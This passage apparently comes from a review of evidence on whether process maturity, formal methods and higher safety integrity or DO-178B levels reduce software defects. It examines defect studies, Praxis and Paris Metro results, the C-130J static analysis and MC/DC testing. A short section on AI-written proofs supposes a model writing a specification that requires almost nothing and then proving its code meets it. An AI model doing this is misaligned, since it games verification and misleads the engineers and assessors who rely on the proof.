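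More mature processes could also remove only the easy defects and leave the serious ones. Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter (2012), in *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?*, examined this using 7,545 defects from a 7.7-million-line inventory system that a contractor developed for one customer over twenty years. The contractor rose from level 1 to level 3 in the first twelve years, slipped to level 2 for a year, and was at level 5 by the end. It seems to be the same division as in the earlier regressions. If so, those regressions provide little evidence about levels 4 and 5.

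The developer and the customer both reviewed the severity of each defect. A severe defect crashed the system or stopped a function from working, and a minor one was an inconvenience or cosmetic. The regression then estimated the probability that a defect, once found, would be severe:

| Where people found the defects | Severe share at level 1 | Severe share at level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Development, average project | 64% | 53% |
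| Development, simple project | 61% | 60% |
| Development, complex project | 66% | 45% |
| Development, small project | 58% | 61% |
| Development, large project | 69% | 44% |
| Production, average project | 80% | 26% |

If the total number of production defects had stayed the same, severe ones would have fallen to about a third. Other studies found that the total falls too, so the reduction in severe defects could be much larger.

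The development result depends heavily on the model. Among the 6,190 development defects, the plain correlation between maturity and severity was −0.009, practically zero. The effect appears once the model allows for higher-level projects being more complex and for maturity helping complex projects more. Those allowances are reasonable, but other reasonable models might give a different answer. The production result depends less on the model, because the correlation was −0.15 even without controls. However, the effective sample is smaller than 7,545 defects suggests, since the level changed only a few times in twenty years. It also usually rose over time, while the programmers and the customer were getting to know the system. Harter and colleagues (2012) checked for team experience and turnover and found no significant effect of either.

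They also mention a case with the opposite result. Over nine years of a quality programme, Hewlett-Packard reduced the density of defects found after release sixfold but reduced critical and serious defects only 2.5-fold, apparently because it eliminated the easy defects first.

### Studies that found less

Shah, Morisio and Torchiano (2012), in *The Impact of Process Maturity on Defect Density*, compared delivered defects per unit of size in 61 projects. The difference between projects developed under CMMI and the others was small and not statistically significant. Among the CMMI projects, those at level 1 had significantly more defects than those at level 3. They concluded that the process matters, but less than one might expect.

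These results are compatible. Developers outside CMMI may follow some other structured process, so the first comparison may be between two groups of fairly disciplined teams. The comparison of levels 1 and 3 is closer to a test of discipline.

According to Shah's doctoral thesis, *Empirical Characterization of Software Quality* (2014), the CMMI data came from Capers Jones's consultancy. El Emam and Goldenson report that an earlier Jones company filled gaps in its records by asking teams to recall their effort and by estimating missing defect counts from similar companies that had kept them. They thought this was defensible given the size of the database. If gaps in the Jones data that Shah used were filled in the same way, and analysts judged similarity partly by maturity, some of the difference between levels would come from the estimates.

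El Emam and Goldenson also report McGarry and colleagues' study of fifteen projects in one company. Higher-rated projects did better on every measure, but the evidence was not strong. A sample of fifteen projects is too small to detect anything but a large effect.

Agrawal and Chari studied which factors still matter once an organisation is at level 5. They counted the defects that customers found in the first three months of use in 37 projects, almost all business software, from four outsourcing companies. Of the factors they tested, including staff capability, complexity, schedule pressure and changing requirements, only program size predicted the number of defects. They inferred that mature processes reduce the effects of the other factors.

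They had no projects from lower levels, so they couldn't show this. Only 31 projects had defect data, so the regression could have missed real effects of several factors. Even size explained only about a third of the variation in defects, and predictions for other projects were off by 49% on average. By their equation, a program of 100,000 lines has about 16 defects and one of a million lines about 32. It's hard to believe that a program ten times as large has only twice as many faults. Customers probably find only some of the faults in three months, and a smaller share of them in a large program.

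### What else could explain the gains

Companies that improve are more eager to publish their results than companies that don't. El Emam and Goldenson point out that all the case studies they cite are success stories. Low-maturity companies also rarely keep defect records, so there is little data on failed attempts.

The defect counts are hard to compare because Motorola counted mistakes that escaped a development phase, Harter and colleagues (2000) counted defects found in testing, and Agrawal and Chari counted three months of customer reports. Counts also depend on how hard people look for defects. Disciplined organisations probably log more of their defects, which would hide some of the benefit of maturity. A company that tests badly can appear to have few defects until customers start using the product.

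Better staff are the most obvious alternative explanation. A company that can afford years of process work may also hire better programmers, and good programmers may prefer to work there. In Shah's thesis, experience with the platform, the application, and the language and tools all had a significant effect on defect density. El Emam and Goldenson cite one study of a single organisation, by Krishnan and Kellner, that corrected for size and staff capability and still found fewer delivered defects with better processes. None of the studies El Emam and Goldenson reviewed established that process improvements caused the gains.

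Harter and his co-authors partly solved this problem by studying one company for a long time, so hiring policy, management and programming language stayed the same. But the company also had the same customer for twenty years, and that customer learned to explain what it wanted. A safety supplier with a new customer for each project doesn't have that advantage.

El Emam and Goldenson recall an earlier theory that was widely accepted before it was well tested. In 1973, Richard Nolan proposed, based on the budgets of three firms, that company computing departments pass through fixed stages. The theory entered the textbooks, but later studies mostly failed to confirm it. The evidence for the CMM is much better, since most studies point in the same direction, but companies had also adopted the CMM widely before anyone had tested it.

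### From capability scores to safety integrity levels

ISO/IEC 15504, also called SPICE, is a standard for rating processes one at a time on a scale from 0 to 5. An organisation might score 3 for design and 1 for testing. Unusually, its developers organised international trials while they were still writing the standard.

*Validating the ISO/IEC 15504 Measures of Software Development Process Capability* (El Emam and Birk, 1999) tests whether the scores predict project results, using data from the trials. In organisations with more than 50 IT staff, a higher score for design was associated with better results on five of six measures, including customer satisfaction and meeting requirements. Scores for coding were related only to keeping within budget, and scores for integration and testing only to productivity. In smaller organisations, the only link found was between design scores and keeping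 to schedule.

The results came from a questionnaire in which the sponsor of the assessment, or a delegate, chose between "excellent", "good", "fair" and "poor". Sponsors who believe in their process may rate the project generously. None of the measures counted defects, so the study supports the idea that good design practice helps projects but does not show how many faults remain.

Benediktsson, Hunter and McGettrick (2001), in *Processes for Software in Safety Critical Systems*, proposed a minimum capability level for software development at each SIL:

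| SIL | Minimum ISO/IEC 15504 level |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 |

They derived the first two rows by comparing the standards. Even at SIL 1, IEC 61508 requires developers to plan, document, control and verify their work, which is roughly what level 2 means. They only assumed the other two, reasoning that nearly defect-free software needs a defined process and that SIL 4 software also needs statistical control.

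In the trials, on projects where a failure could threaten lives, only 36% of 31 ratings of engineering processes reached level 3. On less critical projects, 52% of 162 ratings reached level 2. The companies were volunteers, so these figures may not represent the industry. Benediktsson and colleagues concluded that engineering practice was not good enough for safety-critical software, and found it hard to accept that their minimum levels were too strict. But they had no failure data, so they couldn't rule out that software from level 1 and level 2 teams rarely failed, which would make the proposed minimum stricter than necessary.

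### How far the results carry over

If Benediktsson and colleagues are right about SIL 1, developers of safety software should already be at maturity level 2 or above. The best evidence that maturity reduces defects comes from the lower levels. Shah and colleagues found a difference between levels 1 and 3, and the regressions on the contractor's 30 products probably covered the same range. The steps between SILs start where this evidence ends. The evidence for levels 4 and 5 is mainly Motorola's in-house figures and the severity study, which modelled the share of severe defects rather than their number.

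Severity in an inventory system is also different from danger in a safety system. A crash is severe for an inventory clerk, but a pressure trip can be designed to close its valve when its computer crashes. A slightly wrong pressure limit might be listed as a minor defect but could cause an explosion.

Trip software also tends to be small, and in the severity study the small and simple projects gained almost nothing during development. In production, however, even small projects did much better at level 5, with the share of severe defects falling from 79% to 33%. Ambiguous requirements also largely cancelled the benefit during development, since a mature process helps people build what the specification describes and is less help when the specification is unclear. This matters because Habli and colleagues trace software failures mainly to mistakes in specification and design.

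Safety engineers also need to know how much results vary, because a process that averages one defect per thousand lines may still produce one product in twenty with ten times as many. El Emam and Goldenson knew of no study that had tested whether higher maturity reduces variation. Agrawal and Chari thought it did, but they had data only from level 5 projects.

We can therefore reasonably expect a disciplined team to leave fewer defects than a chaotic one, perhaps by a factor of two to six between levels 1 and 3. There is much less reason to expect a particular further reduction between a disciplined team and a stricter one.

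### When AI writes the code

All of these figures describe human teams. In 2007, Agrawal and Chari thought most published results were dated because programming languages and tools had changed. Using an AI system to write the code is a larger change, since it replaces the people whose mistakes the process was designed to catch. An organisation could keep its level 5 rating even though the main source of its defects had changed.

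Level 4 practices are particularly vulnerable when AI systems do the design work, because they depend on past data. A Motorola team could estimate from similar projects how many mistakes its designers would make, and then judge whether its reviews had caught enough of them. If the team expects 100 mistakes and reviewers find 85, it appears to meet its 85% target. But if an AI system made 200 mistakes, the reviewers have caught fewer than half. The team would have to collect new data for each model it used, and perhaps for each new version.

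Peer review may also lose some of its value if the same model writes and checks the code. Knight and Leveson's programmers made many of the same mistakes despite working separately, and two copies of one model have much more in common than two people do. Written requirements, independent tests and control of changes don't depend on who wrote the code, so they should carry over better to code written by a model.

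AI could make the original question easier to answer, however. It would be too expensive to have a hundred human teams write the same program, half with design reviews and half without. A company can run this experiment with one AI model in an afternoon. Because the same model would do the work in both groups, the result could not be explained by differences in staff, which have confounded maturity research from the start. The result would apply only to that model and that kind of program.

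## How few defects have formal methods left in industrial projects?

Formal methods apply mathematics to the product itself, whereas process maturity describes an organisation and at best makes defects in a particular product less likely. Engineers use formal methods to specify what a program should do or to check what it does, and can sometimes show that a whole class of fault is absent for every possible input. IEC 61508 highly recommends them for specifying SIL 4 software. Several companies have used them on real safety and security systems and published how many defects were found after delivery.

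### What the mathematics can rule out

Suppose the pressure trip averages its last eight readings to smooth out noise. The program keeps them in an array, a row of slots numbered 0 to 7, and a variable i holds the number of the next slot to fill. After storing a reading, the program adds one to i and, if i is then greater than 8, sets it back to 0.

The program has a mistake. It doesn't reset i when it reaches 8, so the next reading overwrites the memory next to the last slot. The program may pass every test if that memory is an unused byte, but the trip may never act if it holds the pressure limit.

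To prove that i stays in range, an engineer assumes that it is between 0 and 7 when a reading arrives, and tries to show that it still is afterwards. Adding one gives a number from 1 to 8. The faulty check leaves 8 unchanged, so the proof fails. If the programmer corrects the check to "greater than 7", an 8 becomes 0 and the other values are already in range. Because i starts at 0, it then always stays in range, whatever the transmitter sends.

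A static analyser examines code without running it. A sound analyser works out a range that includes every value a variable could take, and passes the code only if the whole range is safe. It may raise false alarms, but it never misses an error of the type it checks for. Many tools look for likely bugs without this guarantee. *Correctness by Construction* (Chapman, 2005) argues that soundness depends on the programming language, because most languages leave the meaning of some statements to the compiler writer. SPARK, which Chapman helped to design, is a subset of Ada in which every program has only one meaning.

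Proving that the average is correct, and not just that i stays in range, requires a formal specification, which defines "correct" in mathematical notation. Writing one often exposes gaps in the requirement. For example, what should the trip do just after power-up, when it has only three readings? Does a reading from a broken transmitter count as one of the eight? An engineer can then prove that the code meets the specification, but the code will still be wrong if the specification has the wrong pressure limit.

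### What counts as a low defect density

Practitioners usually compare projects by defect density, the number of defects per thousand lines of code (KLOC). Ladkin reports that in 2004 he and three other safety specialists, John McDermid, Martyn Thomas and Peter Amey, agreed that good practice delivers fewer than one defect per KLOC. Two years later, McDermid and Kelly called one defect per KLOC "world class" and anything under 0.1 exceptional, as quoted in *Experience with static analysis* (Stroud, 2026).

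If the trip's software has 5,000 lines and defects occur at random, one defect per 1,000 lines means about five defects and less than a 1% chance of having none. At 0.1 defects per 1,000 lines, the chance of having none is about 60%.

These yardsticks come from experience, not a survey. Two of the four specialists also had ties to Praxis, the British company with the best published results. Amey worked there, and Thomas had founded it.

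### The published record

Chapman, also of Praxis, gives densities for five of its projects. The table adds two projects by other companies.

| Project | Lines of code | Formal methods used | Defects per KLOC after delivery | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDIS, air traffic information (1992) | 197,000 | Specification and part of the design, almost no proof | 0.75 | 16 months |
| SHOLIS, helicopter operations on ships (1997) | 27,000 | Specification, proof, SPARK | 0.22 | Not given |
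| MULTOS CA, smart-card security (1999) | 100,000 | Specification, SPARK for the key functions | 0.04 | Not given |
| Naval stores management (2001) | 39,000 | Strong static analysis | 0.05 or 0.087 | Not given |
| Tokeneer, biometric access control (2003) | 10,000 | Specification, proof, SPARK | 0 | Not given |
| Paris Metro line 14, driverless trains (1998) | 86,000 | B method, with proof from model to code | 0 | About 9 years |
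| DUST-EXPERT, advice on dust explosions | 33,000 | Specification, a few hand proofs | Just under 1 | Not given |

The 16-month figure for CDIS comes from Hall (2019), the system's chief designer, in *Aviation*. CDIS had a ten-year warranty against the most serious defects, and Amey (2004), in *Dear Sir, Yours faithfully*, calls the system exceptionally trouble-free over its first decade.

The Paris software runs the safety-critical functions of a driverless metro line. In the B method, engineers write an abstract model of the program, refine it in steps until a tool can translate it into code, and prove that each step is consistent with the one before. The Paris project produced more than 100,000 lines of B this way. Engineers at ClearSy, the company behind the main B tools, reported in 2007 that nobody had found a bug in the software since the proof, either in testing or in service, and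 that it was still at version 1.0. This is the strongest result in the table, because trains have run on the software every day and the follow-up is long.

Adelard, a British safety consultancy, built DUST-EXPERT for HSE to help engineers design plants where dust might explode. *The Development of a Commercial "Shrink-Wrapped Application" to Safety Integrity Level 2*, by Clement, Cottam and colleagues, reports that the team specified the whole program in a formal notation, then translated its core by hand into Prolog, a programming language whose compilers miss clerical errors. The user interface, about half of the code, is in C++. After testing, the team knew of 31 faults. Only one was even remotely related to safety, a coding slip that let users bypass the password on part of the database. A few more faults appeared after release, none of them related to safety.

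### What the densities count

SHOLIS had 0.22 defects per KLOC after delivery, or about six in total, yet Amey reports that nobody found an error in it during sea trials and initial deployment. The difference may come from Praxis's definition of a defect, which Chapman gives as any error in a delivered item, including documents and manuals. Some of the six may therefore have had nothing to do with the code. This definition makes the Praxis figures look worse than a count of software faults alone. On the other hand, because the formal specification defines correct behaviour, a program that follows it may not count as defective even if the specification records a mistaken request from the customer.

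The defect density also depends on which lines are counted. *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?*, by King, Hammond and colleagues, shows that the SHOLIS source files had 133,000 lines, of which 27,000 were declarations and statements. The rest were blank lines, comments and the annotations that the SPARK tools need. Ladkin quoted the same density but described the 27,000 lines as including comments and annotations. Counting all 133,000 lines would give a density of about 0.045 defects per thousand lines.

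Some of the figures are based on only a few defects. Chapman's 0.05 for the naval stores system comes from two defects, and the 0.087 in a chart in Hall's *Realising the Benefits of Formal Methods* (2007) comes from about three. For Tokeneer, finding no defects in 10,000 lines rules out only densities above about 0.3 at 95% confidence, by the same reasoning that gives the length of a failure-free test. That bound also assumes that people looked hard enough to find any defects there were. Tokeneer was a demonstration project for the US National Security Agency, so it didn't go through years of ordinary use that might have revealed faults. The agency later published the code, and one outsider, in *A Look at Zero-Defect Code* (2008), examined a small part of it and "was not impressed".

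Stroud, who works at Adelard, shows how much the count depends on who is counting. He ran a bug-finding tool on the input and output modules of a widely used process automation system. The tool reported 2,462 possible defects in about 166,000 lines, or 14.85 per KLOC. Sorting these by hand left 95 significant findings, covering 13 distinct issues. Stroud judged that eight of the issues mattered, which is 0.07 per KLOC over the 120,000 lines he finally counted. EDF, the French electricity company, reported the same density for a recent nuclear project, in a customer story published by the maker of its analysis tool.

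A density of 0.07 is exceptional by McDermid and Kelly's yardstick. But for Stroud's modules, it counts only the defects that one tool and one analyst found in software already in wide use, and other methods might have found more. Six of the eight defects were race conditions, in which two activities use the same data at once and the result depends on their timing. Stroud calculates that one of these would affect a given device about once in 21 years, so a test team would almost certainly miss it.

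Customers' reports can undercount defects because customers don't inspect code. According to Thomas, analysts examining avionics software found about one defect in every 250 lines of SPARK. That is 4 per KLOC, far more than Praxis's customers reported.

### Where the remaining bugs lay

Hall, a self-described enthusiast for formal methods, calls the hope of zero-defect software "nonsense" and says that proof guarantees correctness no more than testing does. Project records help explain his view.

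The SHOLIS team recorded 330 faults during development. The specification was in Z, a notation that combines set theory and logic, and the engineers wrote roughly 150 proofs about it. This work found about 50 mistakes that earlier reviews had missed, whereas writing test cases from the same specification took similar effort and found four. For the code, the SPARK tools generated about 9,000 statements to prove. Of these, 5,900 concerned errors such as an array index out of range, a division by zero or a number too large to store. The team proved the whole program free of such errors, but proved only the SIL 4 parts correct against the specification.

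Later tests still found faults in places that the proofs did not reach:

- Many of those found in the final system tests came from the requirements themselves or from mistakes in turning them into Z.
- Two small but critical calculations had faults that involved rounding, which the SPARK proof rules could not handle precisely.
- The compiler's optimiser had a bug, so the team switched it off.
- The system had to keep working while somebody pulled out and replaced circuit boards, which Amey says nobody can specify in Z, and this caused late problems.

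The MULTOS record has a similar pattern. Hall reports that 137 of the team's mistakes began in the specification. The team caught 57 of them while designing the architecture and 52 during detailed design and coding. Developers' tests caught 23, the customer's tests caught four, and one remained when the system went into operation.

DUST-EXPERT had a different weak point, its database of 17,600 values for the properties of different dusts. When the developers checked a printout by hand against the source book, they found about 70 errors, which even a perfect proof of the program would not have removed.

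Academic projects have since taken proof much further. CompCert is a C compiler with a computer-checked proof that its main translation steps preserve the meaning of the program. Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested it and other C compilers on millions of randomly generated programs, and in 2011 they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. The errors they found in CompCert were in parts that had no proof. After its developers fixed these, the team found no further case of CompCert producing wrong code in about six years of processor time. They found no optimisation bugs in CompCert, but they found some in every other compiler.

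Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that testing had found 16 defects in seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C, and that proving the code correct had then found another 144. Their proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and a few hundred lines of assembly code were correct.

In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and three colleagues at the University of Washington found 16 bugs in three distributed systems (programs that run on several computers at once) whose developers had proved them correct. Some of the bugs crashed servers or gave clients wrong answers. None was in the proved protocols. Most were in the thin layer of unproved code that connected the systems to the network and the disk, and the rest were in the specifications and the verification tools. The proofs were valid but relied on false assumptions about the systems' surroundings.

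### Proofs written with AI

Until recently, few projects could afford proofs on this scale. The seL4 team spent about 20 person-years on proofs and tools, and about two on designing and writing the kernel. By 2026, AI systems could write long proofs for a small program to check. The program accepts only valid steps, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a model wrote them. This should greatly reduce the cost of projects like seL4. It would have saved much less on SHOLIS, where King and colleagues put the proofs at 7% of the effort.

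The SHOLIS record also suggests that using AI to complete proofs might remove one way of finding mistakes. The most common type of Z proof exposed 32 mistakes. In ten of these cases the proof could have succeeded anyway, and the engineers noticed the mistake only because they had to understand the specification in depth. In six of the ten, the specification was consistent but described something the customer did not want. A model whose only task is to complete the proof would not be checking for such mistakes. It might catch them if engineers also gave it the informal requirements and asked it to compare the specification with them.

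Having the model write the specification as well is riskier, because it could produce a specification that requires almost nothing and a valid proof that its code meets it. Engineers would then have to put the effort they save on proofs into reading specifications.

### Formal design or thorough testing?

Even if the densities are right, the formal methods may not be the reason for them. CDIS provides the nearest thing to a controlled comparison, because Praxis designed some of its modules formally and others informally. Praxis gave its fault records to outside researchers, and Pfleeger and Hatton (1997), in *Investigating the influence of formal methods*, analysed them. Finney (1998), in a thesis on formal methods, reproduces their data from before delivery:

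| | Formal design | Informal design |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes due to faults, per KLOC | 19.6 | 21.0 |
| Modules changed because of faults | 78% | 71% |
| Faults per module in unit tests | 0.46 | 0.70 |

The first two rows show almost no benefit. The formal modules did better in unit tests, which check one module at a time. Finney's tables give different numbers of informal modules, 469 in one and 692 in another, but using 469 would raise the informal figure to about 1.04 and widen the gap. The formal modules also did better after delivery, according to Tian's lecture notes *Empirical Software Engineering* (2014), which review the study.

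But the formal modules handled the data and the network, while the informal ones included the user interface, which Praxis built with a standard IBM package. Interfaces may get more fault reports simply because users see the mistakes in them.

Testing was also unusually thorough, since the contract required the unit tests to run every statement in the program. Reviewers and testers found about 3,265 faults before delivery, so formal design had left roughly 17 faults per KLOC for them to find. About 148 more, or 0.75 per KLOC, came to light after delivery. Finney mentions 273 problems after delivery, presumably because many reports did not turn out to be new faults. On either count, reviews and tests removed more than 90% of the known faults.

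Pfleeger and Hatton found another possible explanation. The code was unusually simple, with modules that depended little on each other, and this was equally true of the informal modules. They thought the formal specification had probably led to this simplicity, which made the tests more effective. If so, neither formal methods nor testing would have done as well alone. Tian summarises the evidence as inconclusive, with some indications in favour of formal methods.

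Finney is critical of IBM's claims about CICS, software that banks and airlines use to process transactions. IBM reported that code specified in Z had 2.5 times fewer customer-reported problems in its first eight months than other code. But only 37,000 lines came fully from Z, IBM did not choose them at random, and the comparison probably included old code with years of accumulated reports. Customers had also had little time to use the new functions.

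None of the other projects had a comparison group, and they also had exceptional staff. The four engineers who wrote the SHOLIS proofs, for example, were experienced mathematicians and software engineers who had worked with formal methods for several years. Most of the reports come from people with something to sell. Praxis High Integrity Systems' *Recent Results with Correctness by Construction and SPARK* (2005) urges buyers to demand fewer than 0.1 defects per KLOC and a warranty. The warranty counts in Praxis's favour, because the company had to repair defects at its own expense and would have lost money if there had been many. But companies rarely publish the defect counts of formal projects that went badly, and nobody knows how many such projects there were.

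Hall compares Praxis with ordinary developers using figures from Capers Jones, which fall from 7.5 defects per KLOC at maturity level 1 to 1.05 at level 5. Hall's figure for Praxis, 0.04, comes from a single project, MULTOS CA. The five Praxis projects in Chapman's list had about 160 defects in 373,000 lines, or 0.43 per KLOC. Without CDIS, which used almost no proof, the density falls to 0.07. This is far below the level 5 figure, but Jones's figures cover projects of all kinds, and Praxis chose which of its own to list.

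A better comparison would be with skilled developers who were equally careful but did not use proof. Ladkin reports that Les Hatton, who co-wrote the CDIS study, achieved about 0.24 defects per thousand executable lines of C by following strict rules on how to use the language. That is nearly the same as the 0.22 for SHOLIS, which had a formal specification and thousands of proofs. One case can't show that the proofs were unnecessary, but it leaves open how much of the low defect density came from formal methods and how much from careful developers.

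The SHOLIS team showed that no input could push an array index out of range. That result doesn't depend on staff, sales or defect counts, and anybody with the tools can run the code proofs again. An assessor who has such a proof for the pressure trip can rule out the faulty counter without estimating how likely it was, but still has no figure for the chance that somebody specified the wrong pressure limit.

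## Does software built to a higher level contain fewer faults?

Studies of process maturity and formal methods test parts of strict development separately. A more direct test is to compare the number of faults in software built to two different levels. This would check the assumption, stated in *Software Safety Arguments* by Weaver, McDermid and Kelly, that software developed to a higher SIL is less prone to critical failures.

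Counts of faults by safety integrity level are rare. Weaver and colleagues give some reasons: investigators struggle to tell whether software contributed to an accident, companies keep failure data confidential, and the required failure rates are too low to observe. In *Software Safety: Where's the Evidence?*, McDermid (2001) considered how much evidence could be found that risk varies with level. He questioned some of the assumptions behind the standards and proposed relying more on evidence about the finished product.

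One of the few direct comparisons comes from a military transport aircraft, and Thomas used it in his case against SILs.

### The C-130J analysis

In the mid-1990s, Lockheed was developing the C-130J, a new version of its Hercules transport. Its suppliers were writing the software to DO-178B so that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could certify the aircraft. The UK Ministry of Defence, the first customer, also commissioned an independent static analysis of the software. *Use of Static Code Analysis to Support the Safety Certification of Airborne Software* (Granville and Harrison, 1998) describes that analysis.

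Two companies, Lloyd's Register and Aerosystems, each analysed about half of the chosen software. Dewi Daniels, who led a Lloyd's Register team and wrote the 2022 paper with Tudor, describes the work in *OpenSSL Bug* (2014), a discussion on the safety engineers' mailing list. The teams examined only level A and level B software, because analysing all the software on the aircraft would have cost too much. They used the SPARK tools on the mission computer's program and MALPAS, a tool that works out what each path through a program computes, on the rest.

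Andy German of QinetiQ, a British defence technology company, published the results, first in German and Mooney (2001), *Air Vehicle Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learnt*, and then in CrossTalk (2003), a US defence software journal. The second article gives the number of "anomalies" in each language:

| Language | Anomalies per KLOC, worst | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 500 | 26 to 167 | 12.5 (automatically generated code) |
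| Pascal | 167 | 50 | 50 |
| PLM | – | 20 | – |
| Ada | 50 | 25 | 4.8 (automatically generated code) |
| Lucol | – | 12.5 | – |
| SPARK | – | 4 | – |

The worst C program had one anomaly for every two lines, and the SPARK code had one for every 250. Thomas's slides, which cite the 2001 paper, give one defect in 6 to 60 lines for C. German judged that about 1% of the anomalies had safety implications. Thomas lists some that German had shared, including warnings that a system did not send, misleading data on a display, and a timing fault that made a system run backwards.

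German also reported no significant difference in anomaly rates between level A and level B. Level A requires more extensive testing, so German concluded that even the most extensive testing does not remove the anomalies that static analysis finds. Thomas concluded that higher-SIL practices had not affected the defect rates. But German's article doesn't give the rate for either level, the number of systems at each, or the statistical test, so readers can't tell how large a difference German could have missed.

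### Had the code been through verification?

German's conclusion depends on the developers having already tested the code. In the newsgroup discussion *Ada used in General Aviation (GA) applications*, Amey (2004) wrote that all the code had "already been cleared" to level A or B, and that significant errors remained despite the FAA's approval.

Daniels disagrees, saying in *Thorough Test Suite* (2019), another discussion on the mailing list, that most of the software had not yet been through DO-178B verification. Lockheed's schedule was tight, so the analysts received many programs while the suppliers were still working on them. When Chapman asked whether this was true of all the code, Daniels replied that some of it might have been fully verified, but not the majority.

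He also says the teams recorded everything they found, in about seven categories. The most serious was a software defect that could cause a catastrophic failure, and the least serious was a spelling mistake in a document.

Daniels analysed the worst C program himself. The code did not match the design, and the design did not match the requirements. He was told the supplier had never developed safety-critical software and had used a single contractor to write the program. An engineer who approved software on the FAA's behalf rejected it, and Daniels says Lockheed eventually replaced it with another supplier's program.

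Daniels is the better witness because he did some of the work, while Amey was at Praxis, which sold SPARK and had helped Lockheed with the mission computer. If Daniels is right about the worst program, Amey's "all" must be wrong, because software that the FAA's representative later rejected had not yet been cleared. The dates also fit Daniels's account. He puts the analysis in 1995 and 1996, and the first C-130J did not fly until April 1996. However, he was writing about twenty years later and also had a commercial interest, since in 2014 he ran a company that verifies software to DO-178. After hearing Daniels's account, Thomas wrote that the article "certainly misled me".

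If most of the code had not yet been tested, the comparison between levels A and B largely misses the effect of level A's extra tests. The result could still reflect differences in how the suppliers specified, designed and wrote the software, but DO-178B treats the two levels almost identically in those respects.

The analysis is more useful for comparing languages. Daniels accepts that the SPARK program had fewer anomalies than the average Ada program, which had fewer than the average C program, and that automatically generated code did better than handwritten code. But there was only one SPARK program, and its developers also specified it in a formal notation and proved parts of its behaviour, so its result can't be attributed to the language alone. Results also varied more between suppliers than between languages. According to Daniels (2014), in *Autonomous Vehicles and "Hacking" Threats*,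 the best C program had a lower defect rate than the average Ada program.

His account also helps to explain why this SPARK code had so many more anomalies per KLOC than the projects Praxis had delivered, since the C-130J teams were examining work in progress.

The worst program showed that a level B label does not indicate a supplier's skill, but the certification process kept that program off the aircraft. A standard can make software in service safer because assessors reject bad products, even if the required techniques do little to improve the code. A fault count taken before the final assessment does not measure that benefit.

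### What separates level A from level B

DO-178B sets 66 objectives for level A, 65 for level B, 57 for level C and 28 for level D. The one objective that applies only to level A is a test-coverage criterion called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Level A developers must also have someone independent check their work on 25 objectives, compared with 14 at level B. In the same issue of CrossTalk, Timothy Budden lists twenty kinds of document that developers must produce. Level A is stricter than level B for only two, the test procedures and the test results.

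A coverage criterion defines how much of the code the tests must exercise. Suppose the pressure trip has two transmitters, A and B, and should close the valve if either reads high. One line of the program should check two conditions, "A is high or B is high", but the programmer copied the first condition and forgot to change the letter, so the line checks A twice.

A tester runs the program once with both readings high and once with both low. The valve correctly closes the first time and stays open the second. These two tests run the line and produce both outcomes, which meets level B's requirement for decision coverage. MC/DC also requires the tester to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. This takes a test with only reading B high, and the mistake shows up there because the valve wrongly stays open.

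The number of tests needed for MC/DC grows roughly in proportion to the number of conditions. For a decision with ten independent conditions, 11 tests can be enough, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

### Does the extra criterion find extra faults?

Critics in the aviation industry said that MC/DC was expensive and found few errors, but companies did not publish their test results. Dupuy and Leveson (2000), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion on the HETE-2 Satellite*, tried it on about 6,000 lines of C that controlled the orientation of a scientific satellite. They wrote tests from the specification alone, measured which parts of the code those tests missed, and then added tests until they met the MC/DC criterion.

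The missed parts mostly handled errors, such as a faulty sensor reading or a clock that jumped backwards. Most of the added tests found nothing wrong, but a few found mistakes. In one case, the program had originally used the value 1 to record that the satellite's solar paddles were deployed. The developers later gave each of the four paddles its own bit, so "all deployed" became 15, but some of the code still checked for 1. With its paddles out, the satellite would have calculated its movements as though they were folded. The two calculations gave similar results, so the earlier tests had not revealed the mistake. Another added test crashed the program by giving it a bad reading from a magnetic sensor.

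Comparing level B with level A requires knowing how many of these mistakes decision coverage would have missed. Dupuy and Leveson describe one problem that only MC/DC exposed, and they say it would have caused no damage. Decision coverage would have found the paddle mistake, although they point out that this was lucky. The line joined its conditions with OR, and decision coverage could have missed the mistake if the line had used AND.

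Only 11% of the program's decisions had more than one condition, and for the other 89% MC/DC and decision coverage are identical. The study is therefore good evidence for measuring coverage, which level B developers must do anyway, but weak evidence for MC/DC. Measuring coverage and designing the extra tests took about 40% of the total testing time, but reaching MC/DC was not much harder than reaching decision coverage.

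How much MC/DC adds depends on how programmers write their code. If they split a complicated decision into a series of simple ones, each with a single condition, the criterion requires fewer tests. *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC* (Gay, Rajan and colleagues, 2014) found that testing code in this form costs much less, which gives developers an economic incentive to "cheat", but also finds fewer faults. The paper recommends measuring MC/DC on a version of the code that keeps the complicated decisions. *Observable Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Whalen, Gay and colleagues, 2013) reports that the results also depend heavily on which variables the testers watch. A test can run a faulty line and still pass if testers watch only the valve and a later step in the program hides the wrong value.

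Two level A programs can therefore both reach 100% coverage after tests of very different strength. NASA projects must reach 100% MC/DC on every safety-critical software component, not just those at a top level, unless the responsible authority approves an exception.

### What a null result can show

Even if every program on the C-130J had been finished and tested, finding no difference between levels A and B would be weak evidence about the levels in general.

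The total number of anomalies is a poor measure of danger. If 1% of the anomalies in level B code affected safety, and level A code had a tenth as many of those but the same number of harmless ones, level A's total would be less than 1% lower. An analyst would not notice that difference among programs whose anomaly rates ranged from 4 to 500 per thousand lines of code.

Differences between suppliers could hide much larger effects. Suppose the analysts had five systems at each level, and a typical system's anomaly rate was either four times the average or a quarter of it. The averages for the two levels would then have to differ by a factor of about seven to be significantly different on a standard statistical test. Even if Level A suppliers had made only a third as many mistakes of every kind, German would probably still have reported no difference.

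Counting only dangerous faults in finished software creates a different problem, because there are so few. Bishop estimates that a fairly typical SIL 1 project of 200,000 lines had one or two dangerous faults left when it went into operational testing. He calculates that each step up in SIL requires ten times fewer dangerous faults for a given amount of code, so a SIL 2 program of the same size should usually have none. A difference of one or two faults between the programs could easily arise by chance.

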